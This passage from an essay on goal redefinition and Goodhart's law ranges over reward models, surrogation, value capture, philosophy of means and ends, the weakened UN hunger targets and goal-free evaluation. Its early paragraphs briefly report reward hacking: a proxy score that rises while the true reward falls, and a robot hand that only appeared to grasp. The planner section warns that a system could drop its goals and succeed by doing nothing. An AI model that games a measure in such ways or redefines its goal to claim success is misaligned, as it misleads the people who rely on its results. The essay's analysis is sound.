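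All of these experiments measured success in two ways. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall only because they kept computing it after using it to train the proxy. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would have seen steady improvement. If she had adopted that score as her criterion of success, she could have reported her worst model as her best without falsifying any numbers. In a real project, the second measure is human judgement. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a model because it is expensive, and the same expense gives developers a reason to check it less often.

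Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold reward is itself a proxy. People sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. The paper mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The experiment could not detect such errors, because that would have required a third measure.

### Managers who mistake the measure for the strategy

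Accounting researchers have studied managers who make the same mistake as a developer who forgets about the gold reward. Suppose a company's strategy is to satisfy its customers, and it tracks this with a survey. A manager who knows that the survey is an imperfect guide will worry about unhappy customers who never fill it in, but another may come to think of the survey score as customer satisfaction itself. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) calls this mistake *surrogation*, which means acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. Surrogation resembles goal displacement, except that the lost end is a strategy and the means is a number.

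Choi and colleagues suspected that pay makes surrogation worse. Psychologists have found that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one instead, and a bonus tied to a single number makes that number come to mind easily. In two experiments, managers were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, ran an experiment with 80 people recruited online. Each played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose one of nine numbered ways to cut costs. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but they could reduce its quality, which might harm very young, old or sick residents. Half the participants got a fixed payment and half got 20% of the plant's savings. Akinyele took a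 higher option number to mean more surrogation. The average was 4.6 with fixed pay and 7.0 with the bonus. He also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and cared only about savings, and the other half that it was flexible and listened to warnings, but this made no significant difference.

This experiment probably did not measure surrogation. People who earn more by saving more may choose larger savings even though they know the water is getting worse. They would be putting their own interests first, not confusing savings with the good of the city. Akinyele allows that surrogation can be conscious, but conscious surrogation is hard to distinguish from ordinary self-interest.

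*Surrogation* provides better evidence because it doesn't have this problem. It found that having a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even when nobody's pay depended on it. It also supported the idea that surrogation takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the strategy separate. These findings suggest that fixed salaries would not be enough to prevent surrogation.

The experiments point to two things that help. One is to use several measures, as in the 2012 experiments. According to NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, the bank Wells Fargo replaced its emphasis on one standard with a range of customer measures after its fraud scandal. But in research cited by Ordóñez and colleagues, people with several goals tended to concentrate on just one. In another study, people whose quantity and quality goals were both difficult sacrificed quality, presumably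 because quantity is easier to count. Even a company with more measures of quality than of quantity may therefore get mostly quantity.

The other way to reduce surrogation is to let managers choose the strategy. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi and colleagues found that managers who had selected the strategy themselves were less prone to surrogation. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. They conclude that involvement in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. It can hardly be necessary in general, since using several measures also reduced surrogation in their earlier experiments. But the finding suggests that companies won't reduce surrogation by consulting managers about a strategy the board has already chosen.

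An employee can also focus on the wrong thing without any surrogation. Ordóñez and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a brochure paragraph containing both grammatical mistakes and obvious mistakes of content. Students told only to "do your best" were more likely to correct both kinds than students explicitly told to correct one kind. The students with the narrow goal may have understood that the brochure needed to be right in every way, but followed their instructions because the researchers had narrowed the goal for them.

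### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more personal version of the problem. The paper begins with a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, and had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley had brought Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it did not involve enough walking, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on their steps for the day. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

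*Value capture* happens when people with rich and subtle values enter an environment that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simple version takes over their practical reasoning. Nguyen's examples include likes on Twitter, citation rates and grade averages. He thinks we are vulnerable because simple, clear values have an advantage over subtle ones, both when we reason privately and when we justify ourselves to others. For example, it is easier to win an argument by saying "I need 3,000 more steps" than by saying "I think we would enjoy the opera".

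People can use a number to guide their lives without value capture. Nguyen excludes cases where people choose a measure themselves, monitor it, and adapt it in light of their richer values. Someone who bought a Fitbit to get fitter and took it off for a holiday, for example, would have kept control of the measure.

Surrogation and value capture are changes in how people think, whereas goal redefinition is a change in the goal or in how people judge it. The two kinds of change do not always occur together. The staff of the malaria programme might put nets in every report because the donor requires it, while caring as much as ever about deaths. Or a company's strategy document might still list customer satisfaction as the goal long after its managers have come to think only about the survey. In the first case, an outsider would see that the goal had been redefined on paper, but the staff would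 still notice if the nets weren't working. The second case is harder to spot because the official goal hasn't changed.

Value capture can go deeper than surrogation because it may leave nobody who still holds the original goal and can complain that it wasn't met. A manager who confuses a survey with satisfaction still has an employer who wants satisfied customers. If John and Shelley now care about steps for their own sake, they will consider their holiday a success. Nguyen's relative can say that they used to want more from a holiday, but John and Shelley might reply that their tastes have changed.

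It is also hard to say what people have lost if their earlier values were vague. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that value capture can affect values that are still "in the process of developing". A student who arrives at university with a half-formed interest in ideas, and soon cares mainly about her grades, may have had no definite purpose for the grades to replace. Something has probably still gone wrong, but it looks more as if her purpose never formed than as if somebody redefined it.

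### Is all goal redefinition Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law and goal redefinition can each occur without the other:

| Case | Did pressure on the measure weaken its link with the purpose? | Did the standard of success change? |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks' money targets | Yes | No |
| Reward models compared with a gold model | Yes | No |
| Malaria target lowered from 500 deaths to 900 | No | Yes |
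| Drugs for irregular heartbeats | Yes | Yes |

The central banks still wanted low inflation, so they noticed when their chosen measures of money stopped predicting inflation. Gerald Bouey, then governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." A bank that had redefined its goal as controlling the money supply would have had no reason to give up the targets.

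Relaxing the malaria target from 500 deaths to 900 redefines the goal but does not involve Goodhart's law. The programme counts deaths both before and after the change, so there is no proxy that could diverge from the purpose. The same is true when a project gets a later deadline or a bigger budget.

Measuring success by nets instead of deaths introduces a proxy, but the proxy may have been poor from the beginning. In the programme's first year, nets prevented far fewer deaths than the programme had assumed, though nobody had yet done anything to weaken the link between nets and deaths. Similarly, medical costs understated how sick Black patients were even before anyone trained an algorithm to predict costs. People sometimes blame Goodhart's law for any bad measure, but the law covers only measures that become less reliable once they are used as targets.

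Someone could still defend the claim by applying Goodhart's law one level up, to reported success, which is itself a measure that outsiders use to judge how well an agency is doing. For example, an American agency could raise the percentage of project goals it met either by managing its projects better or by replacing their baselines. Replacing the baselines would make the percentage a worse guide to how well it managed projects. This is Goodhart's law, and the agency raises the measure by redefining its goals. Outcome switching also fits, because researchers who report the best of ten outcomes are selecting for luck as well as for a real effect, as in the worked example of the anti-malaria trials.

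This argument seems right about people who change their goals to look successful, but it doesn't cover people who have nobody to impress. The clinic that let its goal fall to the number of patients it was already treating could have done so even if no outsider ever read its reports.

Value capture is an odder exception, because Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires a goal that the optimiser still intends. As long as John and Shelley want a good holiday and chase steps as a way of having one, the widening gap between their step count and the quality of their holiday is a Goodhart effect. Once steps are all they want, the measure is their goal, so on this definition the Goodhart effect has disappeared, even though they are still missing the opera.

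## When it is reasonable to change a goal

John and Shelley could say their holiday taught them that they like walking more than opera. That may be true, because people often find out what they want by trying to get it. Several philosophers and policy theorists argue that goals should change in response to what it takes to reach them. If they are right, refusing to change a goal can be as much of a mistake as changing it too easily.

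### What an end costs

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) rejected the idea that people first settle on an end and then look for means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a fall would injure her seriously. A hungry-looking bear is also on the other side. She decides she would rather stay where she is.

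The argument has four steps:

1. When people adopt an end, they don't yet know what reaching it will involve.
2. The means may cost them other things they value, and reaching the end will have further consequences.
3. Whether the end is worth pursuing depends on all of this, as well as on what attracted them to it.
4. They should therefore treat an end as provisional until they have looked into the means.

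Dewey also thought that an end without means is only a wish. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he says that many people must have dreamed of light without oil or lamps, but it remained a dream until Edison studied how such light occurs and gathered the means to produce it. By this standard, the malaria programme did not really aim to halve deaths until somebody worked out how nets could do it.

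Critics object that Dewey explains only the value of means. If the walker gives up the lake to avoid an injury, avoiding injury is an end that she has not questioned. Either some ends are given, or each end needs another to justify it and the justification never stops. Dewey accepts that any deliberation takes some values for granted, but says that people can question those values on another occasion. The walker might ask next week whether she is too cautious. Dewey also thinks that people decide in each situation how much each value matters. A man who normally buys cheap, durable suits may care more about style when he needs one for job interviews.

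According to the encyclopedia, people who discover that something is too hard to get "prize it less", in the sense that they are less inclined to go after it. That is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the thing itself is worth less. A walker who gives up on visiting a lake because a ditch and a bear are in the way has learnt nothing new about the lake. If the bear left and someone built a bridge over the ditch, she would have as much reason to visit the lake as before.

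Dewey knew people could misuse his view. He criticised "practical" people who accept the world as past customs have made it and look only for some advantage in it. He thought the most important use of intelligence was to find real possibilities. Studying the means can therefore make a goal more ambitious. People had long envied birds, but flying became a serious aim only after they studied how a bird stays in the air.

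### Choosing policies and objectives together

The best-known version of this argument in public policy is the political scientist Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Lindblom imagines an official responsible for policy on inflation. Using what Lindblom calls the root method, the official would list every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. He would then compare all possible policies, including the abolition of markets. Using the branch method, he would aim to keep prices level, bear one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one.

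Lindblom defends the branch method roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about values, and have no agreed rate for exchanging one for another.
2. Even one person's priorities depend on the circumstances. An official may worry about jobs much more when unemployment is 10% than when it is 3%.
3. He therefore cannot say how much inflation he would accept to save jobs until he faces an actual choice between policies.
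4. When he chooses a policy, he also chooses a particular mixture of values.

In the section of his essay titled *Relations between Means and Ends (2b)*, Lindblom says means and ends are "simultaneously chosen". He says officials can choose ends first only to the extent that values are agreed, reconcilable and stable at the margin, which means a little more or less of something would not change people's priorities. The malaria programme comes close to meeting these conditions, since everyone wants fewer deaths, but English fuel poverty policy does not, because people disagree about whether to help many households a little or the coldest ones a lot.

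If officials choose their objectives along with their policies, it is hard to see how anyone could tell a good policy from a bad one. Lindblom's test is whether analysts agree on the policy, even if for different reasons. But they may agree because the policy is easy, or because nobody asked the people who would object. *What Is a Rational Choice* argues that some reference to ends is still necessary.

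Lindblom concedes much of this in the essay's closing section, *Successive Comparison as a System*. He acknowledges that his method has no built-in safeguard for all the relevant values, and that officials who use it may miss excellent policies because no earlier step led towards them. He recommends that agencies employ people with different backgrounds and values, so that some parts of an agency can act as watchdogs for others.

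Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism Dead Yet Flourishing* concludes that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well, but that his case for small steps has a more mixed record. So there is good reason to doubt that agencies can settle all their objectives in advance, but less to trust the ones they adopt along the way.

### Reasoning about final ends

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai disputed this in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). He argued that the means to one end usually affect other ends too, so people who compare means soon have to compare ends. Suppose the only operation that would save a patient's life would also leave him unable to speak. The patient must now decide how much he values a second end, speech, and more information about surgery cannot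 settle that for him.

The patient is deliberating about the end, because he has to work out what a good life would be for him. A defender of Aristotle could say that he is still choosing a means, since he wants a good life and is asking which option would give him one, but "a good life" is too vague to guide the choice.

Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. Richardson argued that people can reason about such ends by *specifying* them, adding detail about what to do, how, when or for whom, while remaining committed to the original end. Someone who wants to help poor families might specify this as teaching their children to read in order to help them. Everything that achieves the specified end also achieves the original one. A specification is better if it fits the person's other ends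 and convictions. If no specification fits, the person may have to revise the end itself.

People can make their goals fit together too easily. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that a set of goals can be coherent because the goals are very vague or because people would have reached them anyway. A volunteer with little free time could specify her goal as reading with poor children who already come to the library every week. This fits her timetable, but many of those children may already read well. Richardson could answer that her goal must also fit her other convictions, such as the belief that the children who are furthest behind need her most. That answer works only if she has such convictions and consults them even when they are inconvenient.

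### Entrepreneurs who start from their means

In a 2001 paper, *Causation and Effectuation*, the management researcher Saras Sarasvathy compared two ways of cooking dinner. One cook chooses a menu and buys the ingredients. The other looks at what is in the cupboards and decides what to make from it. Sarasvathy called the second approach *effectuation*, and argued that many entrepreneurs start businesses this way.

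An effectual entrepreneur starts with who she is, what she knows and whom she knows, and considers what she could do with these means. She then talks to possible partners. Those who join bring money, skills and wishes of their own, so the goal changes as the group grows. She decides how much she can afford to lose instead of estimating how much she might earn. Sarasvathy argues that nobody can reliably predict demand for a product that doesn't exist yet, so a precise goal would rest on guesswork, whereas an entrepreneur knows her means and what she can afford to lose.

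Someone without a fixed goal can call any result a success. Setting an affordable loss in advance partly guards against this, because she can keep to that limit even if her goal changes. If she decided to risk £20,000 and has lost it, she should stop, even if she now has a different business in mind.

The evidence that effectuation improves performance is limited. In a 2009 study, Dew, Read, Sarasvathy and Wiltbank gave the same business problem to 27 expert entrepreneurs and 37 MBA students and asked them to think aloud. The experts were more likely to reason effectually. But the study left out founders who had reasoned in the same way and failed, so it cannot show that effectuation made the experts successful.

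A meta-analysis by Read, Song and Smit, also from 2009, combined 48 earlier studies of new ventures. Ventures did better if their founders had more means, formed partnerships and made use of surprises, but affordable loss had no significant link with performance. The earlier studies were not designed to test effectuation, so the researchers had to match its principles to the available variables. They measured means by variables such as the founders' knowledge and experience. We would expect experienced founders to do better, and we cannot tell from this whether they should start from their means or from a goal. Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper argued in 2015 that the theory was not specified well enough to test properly.

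Entrepreneurs also have more freedom to change their goals than most public agencies. A founder who plans a restaurant and ends up with a catering business has probably let nobody down, except perhaps an investor who wanted a restaurant. But a malaria programme is supposed to protect people, and it lets them down if it ends up as a successful seller of mosquito nets instead.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known argument against letting ends follow means. The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an *adaptive preference*, a preference that changes to fit what is possible without the person choosing or noticing the change. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and ceasing to want it relieves the discomfort. The contentment that follows is poor evidence that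 people are well off, because they would have become content with almost anything.

When aspiration levels fall, staff at a clinic may be happy with a goal of 60 patients a day only because they have stopped thinking about 100.

Elster did not object to people deliberately shaping their own desires, which he called *character planning*. Suppose a runner injures her knee, takes up swimming and tries to enjoy it. She knows what she is doing and why, and can admit that she would still rather run. Elster observed that character planning tends to make people think better of what they can have, as the runner does with swimming, while adaptive preferences make them think worse of what they can't, as the fox does with the grapes.

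He also distinguished adaptive preferences from learning. If the fox decides the grapes are sweet once it has a ladder, its earlier opinion depended on the height of the vine. A fox that had tasted the grapes and disliked them would still not want them.

Similar signs can appear in an organisation's records. If a malaria programme described the number of deaths as its most important figure until the year it missed its target, and has since described it as unreliable, this looks like sour grapes. Its doubts would be more convincing if it had also raised them when deaths were falling quickly.

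Donald Bruckner replied to this kind of criticism in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that many adaptive preferences are rational and that we should judge them by whether the person endorses them on reflection, rather than by how they arose. For example, a woman might love her home town only because she grew up there, and would have loved another town if she had grown up in that one, but this gives her no reason to move. Martha Nussbaum similarly conceded that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the idea, and are probably better off for it.

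Bruckner seems right that where a preference came from doesn't settle whether it is a good one. But reflecting on a preference is a weaker safeguard for people who have never had a decent alternative. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people in severe, lasting poverty may learn to want very little, and they might well endorse their modest wishes if asked.

### A planner that changes its goal

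An automated planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a given goal. If no such series exists, an ordinary planner fails. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta, 2017) describes a system that could instead replace the goal with a similar one it could achieve. The system's simple task shows what a change of goal can preserve or lose.

The system stacked blocks into towers. It always started with the goal of a sturdy tower, which needed a piece of mortar between each pair of blocks. In one example, it had to join four blocks with three pieces of mortar but had only one piece. The planner found no plan. A second part of the system, which monitored the planner, detected the failure and changed the goal:

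| Pair of blocks | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| A on D | With mortar | Without mortar |
| C on A | With mortar | Without mortar |
| B on C | With mortar | With mortar |

The planner could achieve the new goal, which still used the one available piece of mortar. A tower earned one point for each block and one for each pair of blocks joined with mortar. A four-block tower would score 7 with all its mortar and 5 under the new goal. If the system had kept the original goal, it would have built nothing and scored 0.

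Cox and colleagues ran the system 260 times, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. When there was enough mortar, the system did equally well with and without the ability to change its goals. When mortar was scarce, the version with fixed goals could score zero, while the other still earned points. They scored both versions against the maximum for towers with all their mortar. The system could therefore change its goal but not its criterion of success, so a tower worth 5 points still counted as 5 out of 7.

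In this system, a "similar" goal is a more general one. The designers arranged the relations between blocks in a hierarchy, with "on" above "on, with mortar". Any tower that satisfies the original goal also satisfies the new one, so the system drops a requirement without adding an unrelated one. Richardson's specification does the reverse, because it adds detail. Relaxing the malaria target from 500 deaths to 900 makes the goal more general, because any programme that met the first target would also meet the second. Changing the target to 200,000 delivered nets does not, because a programme could cut deaths to 500 without delivering any nets.

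A more general goal can still be worthless. If the tower had to survive an earthquake, one without enough mortar might be no better than a pile of blocks. The change made sense in the experiment because the scoring rule gave points for blocks without mortar. A change is acceptable only if the new goal preserves much of what made the old one valuable and somebody knows what that was.

Repeated changes can also remove everything of value. Cox and colleagues warn that a system free to drop its goals could drop all of them and then succeed by doing nothing. They do not try to solve the harder problem of when a system should change its goal rather than look for a better plan.

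### Four tests for a change of goal

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a particular change:

1. Does it rest on new information about value, or only about feasibility?
2. Do the people who made the change still acknowledge that the old purpose is unmet?
3. Would the people who set the goal have endorsed the change beforehand?
4. Who bears the loss?

Cox and colleagues give a good example of information about value. An army may aim to secure a town centre, but if the battle has moved elsewhere, holding the centre no longer achieves much, and the army can drop that goal without regret. Running out of mortar, by contrast, shows only that a sturdy tower is impossible for now. It may be a good reason to build something else, but it is no reason to think the sturdy tower was unimportant.

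The injured runner and the fox differ on the second question, whether the original goal is still acknowledged. If a programme says "we could not halve deaths, so we are distributing nets", others can still look for drugs or money to meet the original goal. If it says only that its goal is to distribute nets, they may not know that anything is missing. Acknowledging the old goal does little harm beyond embarrassment, so a programme that fails to do so is hard to excuse.

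The third question guards against reasons that people discover only after they have started to fail. The best evidence is a written condition, such as an agreement that if the drugs do not arrive, the programme will spend the money on nets. Without one, it is better for the team to ask its donors or patients than to guess what they would have said, because it will probably guess in its own favour.

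Dewey's walker and Sarasvathy's entrepreneur bear most of the losses from their own decisions, so they have good reason to weigh those losses carefully. An agency can often shift the losses from its decisions onto other people. This matters most when those people have no watchdog of the kind Lindblom wanted, because they may be the only ones who know what they have lost.

A change of goal can be reasonable without doing well on every test. An agency may be right to make what Wildavsky would call an orderly retreat even if it has learned nothing new about what is valuable. In that case, it has all the more reason to acknowledge what it has given up and to look after the people who lose by the change.

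### Two councils with too few buses

Two invented councils each have twelve villages where, every month, 200 people without a car have a hospital appointment. Each council promised an hourly bus from every village so that these people could get to hospital. The service needs four buses, and each council can afford only two.

The first council asks patients what they need. Most say they don't care whether the bus is hourly, as long as they arrive on time. The council replaces the timetable with two minibuses that patients book a day ahead, and 180 of the 200 get to their appointments. It reports that 20 still have no transport and pays for their taxis. It also reports that people can no longer use the service to visit relatives in hospital. When residents approved the original plan, they agreed that appointments would come first if money ran short.

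This change is reasonable. The council lacked buses, but it also learnt that the plan's value did not depend on an hourly service. It still counts all 200 patients, residents had agreed to the priority beforehand, and the council pays for the patients it cannot carry. It also acknowledges that visitors lose something.

The second council keeps the hourly bus but runs it only from the six largest villages, where 130 of the 200 patients live. It calls these villages the "core network" and changes its goal to an hourly service on that network. At the end of the year, it reports that 98% of buses ran on time.

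This change fails all four tests. The council has learnt how many buses it can afford, but nothing about what patients need. In its report, it does not mention the 70 patients in the other villages, who never agreed to the change and bear almost the whole loss. The routes themselves might be defensible, since two buses can't go everywhere. If the council had asked the smaller villages, paid for taxis and continued to count all 200 patients, it could have run the same buses and had a much better case.

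## Judging success after the goal has changed

The second council's bus service succeeded by its revised goal but not by its original one. Nobody at the council knows how many patients reached hospital.

After a project's goal has changed, an evaluator can judge the project by its original goal, its revised goal, or its effects, intended or not. The residents who approved the first plan want to know whether they got what the council promised. The bus manager would reasonably prefer to be judged on what he did with two buses. A patient in one of the smaller villages mostly wants to know whether people like her can get to hospital.

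None of these standards is always right. The original goal may have rested on a mistake, like the malaria target based on records that included other fevers. Somebody may have chosen the revised goal because the project was already meeting it. American law on weapons costs deals with this by testing a programme against both its original and revised baselines, but that works only if everyone still measures the same thing. Judging by effects avoids the choice of goal, but it cannot show whether anyone kept a promise, and effects are usually the hardest to measure.

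### The promise to halve world hunger

In 1996, governments at the World Food Summit in Rome pledged to halve the number of undernourished people from its "present level" by 2015. In September 2000, the UN's Millennium Declaration promised to halve the proportion of people who suffer from hunger by the same year. The UN then turned the declaration into the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), a set of targets for poorer countries. The hunger target was to halve the proportion of hungry people in developing regions between 1990 and 2015.

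A politician could describe all three as "halving hunger by 2015", but it is easier to halve a proportion than a number when the population is growing. If the population grows to *g* times its original size, halving the proportion only requires the number of hungry people to fall to *g*/2 times its original level. The population of the developing regions grew by about 42% over the MDG period, so the number of hungry people had to fall to 71% of its original level, a cut of 29% instead of 50%. If the population had doubled, governments could have met the target without reducing the number of hungry people.

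The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and two other agencies published the final figures in *The State of Food Insecurity in the World* (2015). For each version of the promise, the table gives the share of the planned reduction that took place, the same measure used for the malaria programme.

| Version of the promise | Start | 2014–16 | Target | Share of planned reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
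| Summit as worded: number worldwide, from 1996 | about 931 million | 795 million | 466 million | 29% |
| Summit as FAO scored it: number in developing regions, from 1990–92 | 991 million | 780 million | 495 million | 43% |
| Millennium Declaration: proportion worldwide, from about 2000 | 14.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 54% |
| MDG: proportion in developing regions, from 1990–92 | 23.3% | 12.9% | 11.7% | 89% |

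The first row is the least certain. Its starting figure comes from Pogge (2015), *World hunger books are cooked*, and FAO's main 2015 table has no mid-1990s figure. Pogge's list seems to draw partly on an earlier edition, since it gives 884 million for 2006 where the 2015 table has 942 million for 2005–07. The true result could be a few points higher or lower, but it would still be the worst of the four.

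FAO reported that the developing regions had "almost reached" the MDG target, and that the target could count as achieved, allowing for the reliability of the data. It said the world had missed the Summit goal "by a large margin". Some of its arithmetic is puzzling. It put the MDG shortfall at less than one percentage point, but its rounded figures give about 1.2 points, or roughly 75 million people. It also said the Summit goal required a fall to about 515 million, but half of its own starting figure is 495 million.

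These discrepancies don't affect either verdict, and a reader of the whole report would learn that governments had come much closer to keeping one promise than the other. Jomo Kwame Sundaram, who led the technical work on the report, wrote even more bluntly in a newspaper article, *Let's End Chronic Hunger* (2015), that the MDGs "lowered this level of ambition".

### Pogge's criticism

The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *The Hunger Games*, argues that governments and UN officials weakened the promise in several steps while continuing to describe it as halving hunger. He calculates how many hungry people each version would have allowed in 2015, using the estimates available before FAO changed its method:

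1. The Summit's wording allowed 395 million people worldwide.
2. The Millennium Declaration replaced the number with a proportion and, on his reading, moved the baseline from 1996 to 2000. This allowed 492 million.
3. The MDG moved the baseline to 1990 and left out hungry people in rich countries. This allowed 600 million in the developing countries alone.

The second step depends on how one reads the declaration. Its sentence on hunger gives no starting year. Pogge relies on the phrase "current rates", which comes from the declaration's promise on maternal and child deaths. Still, if someone promises in 2000 to halve something, most people would take its level in 2000 as the starting point.

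Pogge attributes the third step to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, and his closest advisers. Moving the baseline back to 1990 gave population growth ten more years to reduce the proportion. It also let the UN count China's progress in the 1990s, before governments had made the promise. The MDG on extreme poverty had the same backdated baseline, so Annan could report in 2002 that East Asia and the Pacific had met the poverty target in 1999, a year before governments adopted it.

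FAO's final figures support Pogge's emphasis on the baseline. The world achieved 54% of the planned reduction in the proportion of hungry people if progress is measured from about 2000, but 83% if it is measured from 1990–92. Leaving out the rich countries raises the 83% only to 89%.

Pogge says he accepts promises to reduce either the number or the proportion of poor people, but he objects to governments switching from one to the other without saying that the promise has become weaker. *Millions Killed by Clever Dilution of Our Promise* shows that either kind of reduction can be expressed as the other. If the population grows by 20%, halving the number of poor people means cutting the proportion by about 58%, and halving the proportion means cutting the number by 40%.

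His claim about the consequences is harder to accept. In the same paper he applies the three versions to extreme poverty and finds that the number of extremely poor people the target allowed in 2015 rose from 828 million to 1,324 million. He links this difference to about six million extra deaths a year. But the weaker wording could cause those deaths only if governments would have kept the stronger promise, and they missed even the weakest version of the hunger target.

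### Is a proportion a fairer measure?

Using proportions can reasonably be defended. In sub-Saharan Africa the number of undernourished people rose from 176 million to 220 million over the MDG period, but their share of the population fell from 33% to 23%, so a person living there was less likely to be hungry at the end of the period than at the start. This would have been a failure under a target for the number, which would also have been much harder to meet in a country with many births than in one with few. Of the 129 countries that FAO monitored, 72 met the MDG target, and only 29 of those also met the Summit goal.

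If a hungry family's neighbours have healthy children, the proportion of people who are hungry falls, but the family is no better off. A government planning food aid also needs to know how many people to feed. The proportion and the number measure different things, so it makes sense to publish both.

FAO's own defence relied on population growth. It said that because the world had 1.9 billion more people than in 1990–92, about two billion people had been "freed from a likely state of hunger". This seems to assume that all the additional people would otherwise have been hungry. If the proportion of people who were undernourished had stayed at 18.6%, the total in 2014–16 would have been about 1.36 billion, or 560 million more than it actually was. That is a large achievement, but about a quarter of the one FAO claimed.

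Population growth cannot explain every bad number either. FAO says that the number of hungry people in Central Africa more than doubled. Its table shows that the proportion also rose, from 33.5% to 41.3%, although FAO says it fell by 23.4%.

The argument for proportions supports only one of the changes. It doesn't justify measuring from 1990 instead of 2000 or leaving out rich countries. The global malaria strategy also uses rates, but it has done so from the start.

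### A new way of counting the hungry

In 2012, three years before the deadline, FAO changed how it estimated undernourishment. The table shows its figures for the developing regions, in millions of people, as compiled by Pogge.

| Period | Old method | New method, 2012 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | 833 | 980 |
| 1995–97 | 774 | 909 |
| 2000–02 | 821 | 905 |
| 2005–07 | 839 | 870 |
| 2009 | 1,007 | 853 |
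| 2010 | 910 | 852 |

The new method raised the early figures and lowered the most recent ones. This turned an increase of about 9% between 1990–92 and 2010 into a decrease of 13%.

The effect on the MDG target was just as large. To be on schedule, the proportion of hungry people needed to have fallen by about 40% by 2010, four-fifths of the way through the period. Pogge calculates that it had fallen by 20% under the old method, but the figures FAO published in 2015, using the new method, show a fall of 40%. By the old method and the Summit's wording, the number of hungry people worldwide rose by 17% between 1996 and 2010.

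Pogge suspects a political motive for the change of method. The World Bank was reporting rapid progress against poverty while FAO was reporting more hunger, and in 2009 FAO announced that over a billion people were hungry. Governments then convened an expert panel, whose work led to the new method. Pogge considers it bad practice to change a method in the 22nd year of a 25-year exercise, when everyone can see how the change will affect the result. He also finds it incredible that the new series shows hunger falling steadily through the food price crisis of 2006–08, when there were riots in dozens of countries.

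This is circumstantial evidence. Experts may have found real faults in the old method, and they would have had the most experience with it late in the period. Not every later revision made the trend look better, since FAO raised its estimate for 2005–07 from 870 million in the 2012 edition to 927 million in the 2015 edition. Pogge himself accepts that FAO's officials may have had the best intentions.

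Pogge also criticizes FAO's definition of undernourishment, which covers only people who, for over a year, get too little energy for even a sedentary life. A rickshaw driver needs far more energy than that, so he could starve to death before he met the definition. FAO replied that few surveys record what individuals habitually eat and how active they are, and that healthy people's energy needs vary. It therefore used the lower end of the range, to avoid counting people who merely need little food. Pogge answers that FAO should carry out surveys, even small ones, to find out how many hungry people it misses.

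Pogge has the better argument about how many people are hungry, since anyone who reads "795 million hungry people" will probably assume that the figure includes the starving rickshaw driver. But a narrow definition does not by itself make the trend look better. If FAO missed half of all hungry people in both 1990 and 2015, it would still get the percentage reduction right.

A change of method therefore needs a different remedy from a change of goal. FAO recalculated the earlier years by the new method, which is essential because otherwise the trend would mix two ways of counting. If it had also kept publishing the old series until 2015, readers could have seen how much of the final result came from less hunger and how much from the new method.

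### Evaluating without the goals

In 1972, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed *goal-free evaluation* as a way to avoid arguments about which goal to use. The evaluator investigates what a programme actually does, and deliberately doesn't find out what it is meant to do. Consumer magazines test washing machines this way. They check how well a machine cleans clothes, how much water it uses and how often it breaks down, without asking what the manufacturer hoped to achieve.

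For the invented malaria programme, an evaluation could go like this:

1. Someone outside the evaluation team removes statements of the programme's goals from the documents, and asks staff not to mention them.
2. The evaluator visits villages and asks people what has changed in their lives, without asking specifically about nets or malaria.
3. She checks whether the programme caused each change, perhaps by comparing villages that got nets with villages that did not.
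4. She compares the effects with what people in the district need.

She would soon find out about the nets, but without a target of 200,000 nets, or even of 500 deaths, she would have no reason to stop at either number. She might find that families near the road have spare nets, that some people use theirs for fishing, and that a village away from the road has lost a dozen children to malaria. Her findings would be the same even if the programme had changed its goal three times.

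Goal-free evaluation is particularly good at catching effects that nobody planned. In Northern Africa, for example, undernourishment has stayed below or close to 5%, so the region counts as having met the MDG hunger target. Governments achieved this partly by subsidising basic foods. FAO reports that this focus on calories left the quality of diets largely unaddressed, and that more people are becoming overweight. An evaluator who checked only the hunger target would have no reason to look at obesity, but a goal-free evaluator who asked about people's health would almost certainly notice it.

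The usual objection is that the evaluator brings in goals of her own. A programme has countless effects, and she has to decide which to measure and which are good. If she cares about children's health, she may notice the deaths but miss that women now spend less time nursing sick relatives. The programme's official goals may be self-serving, but anyone can read them, whereas hers may be unstated.

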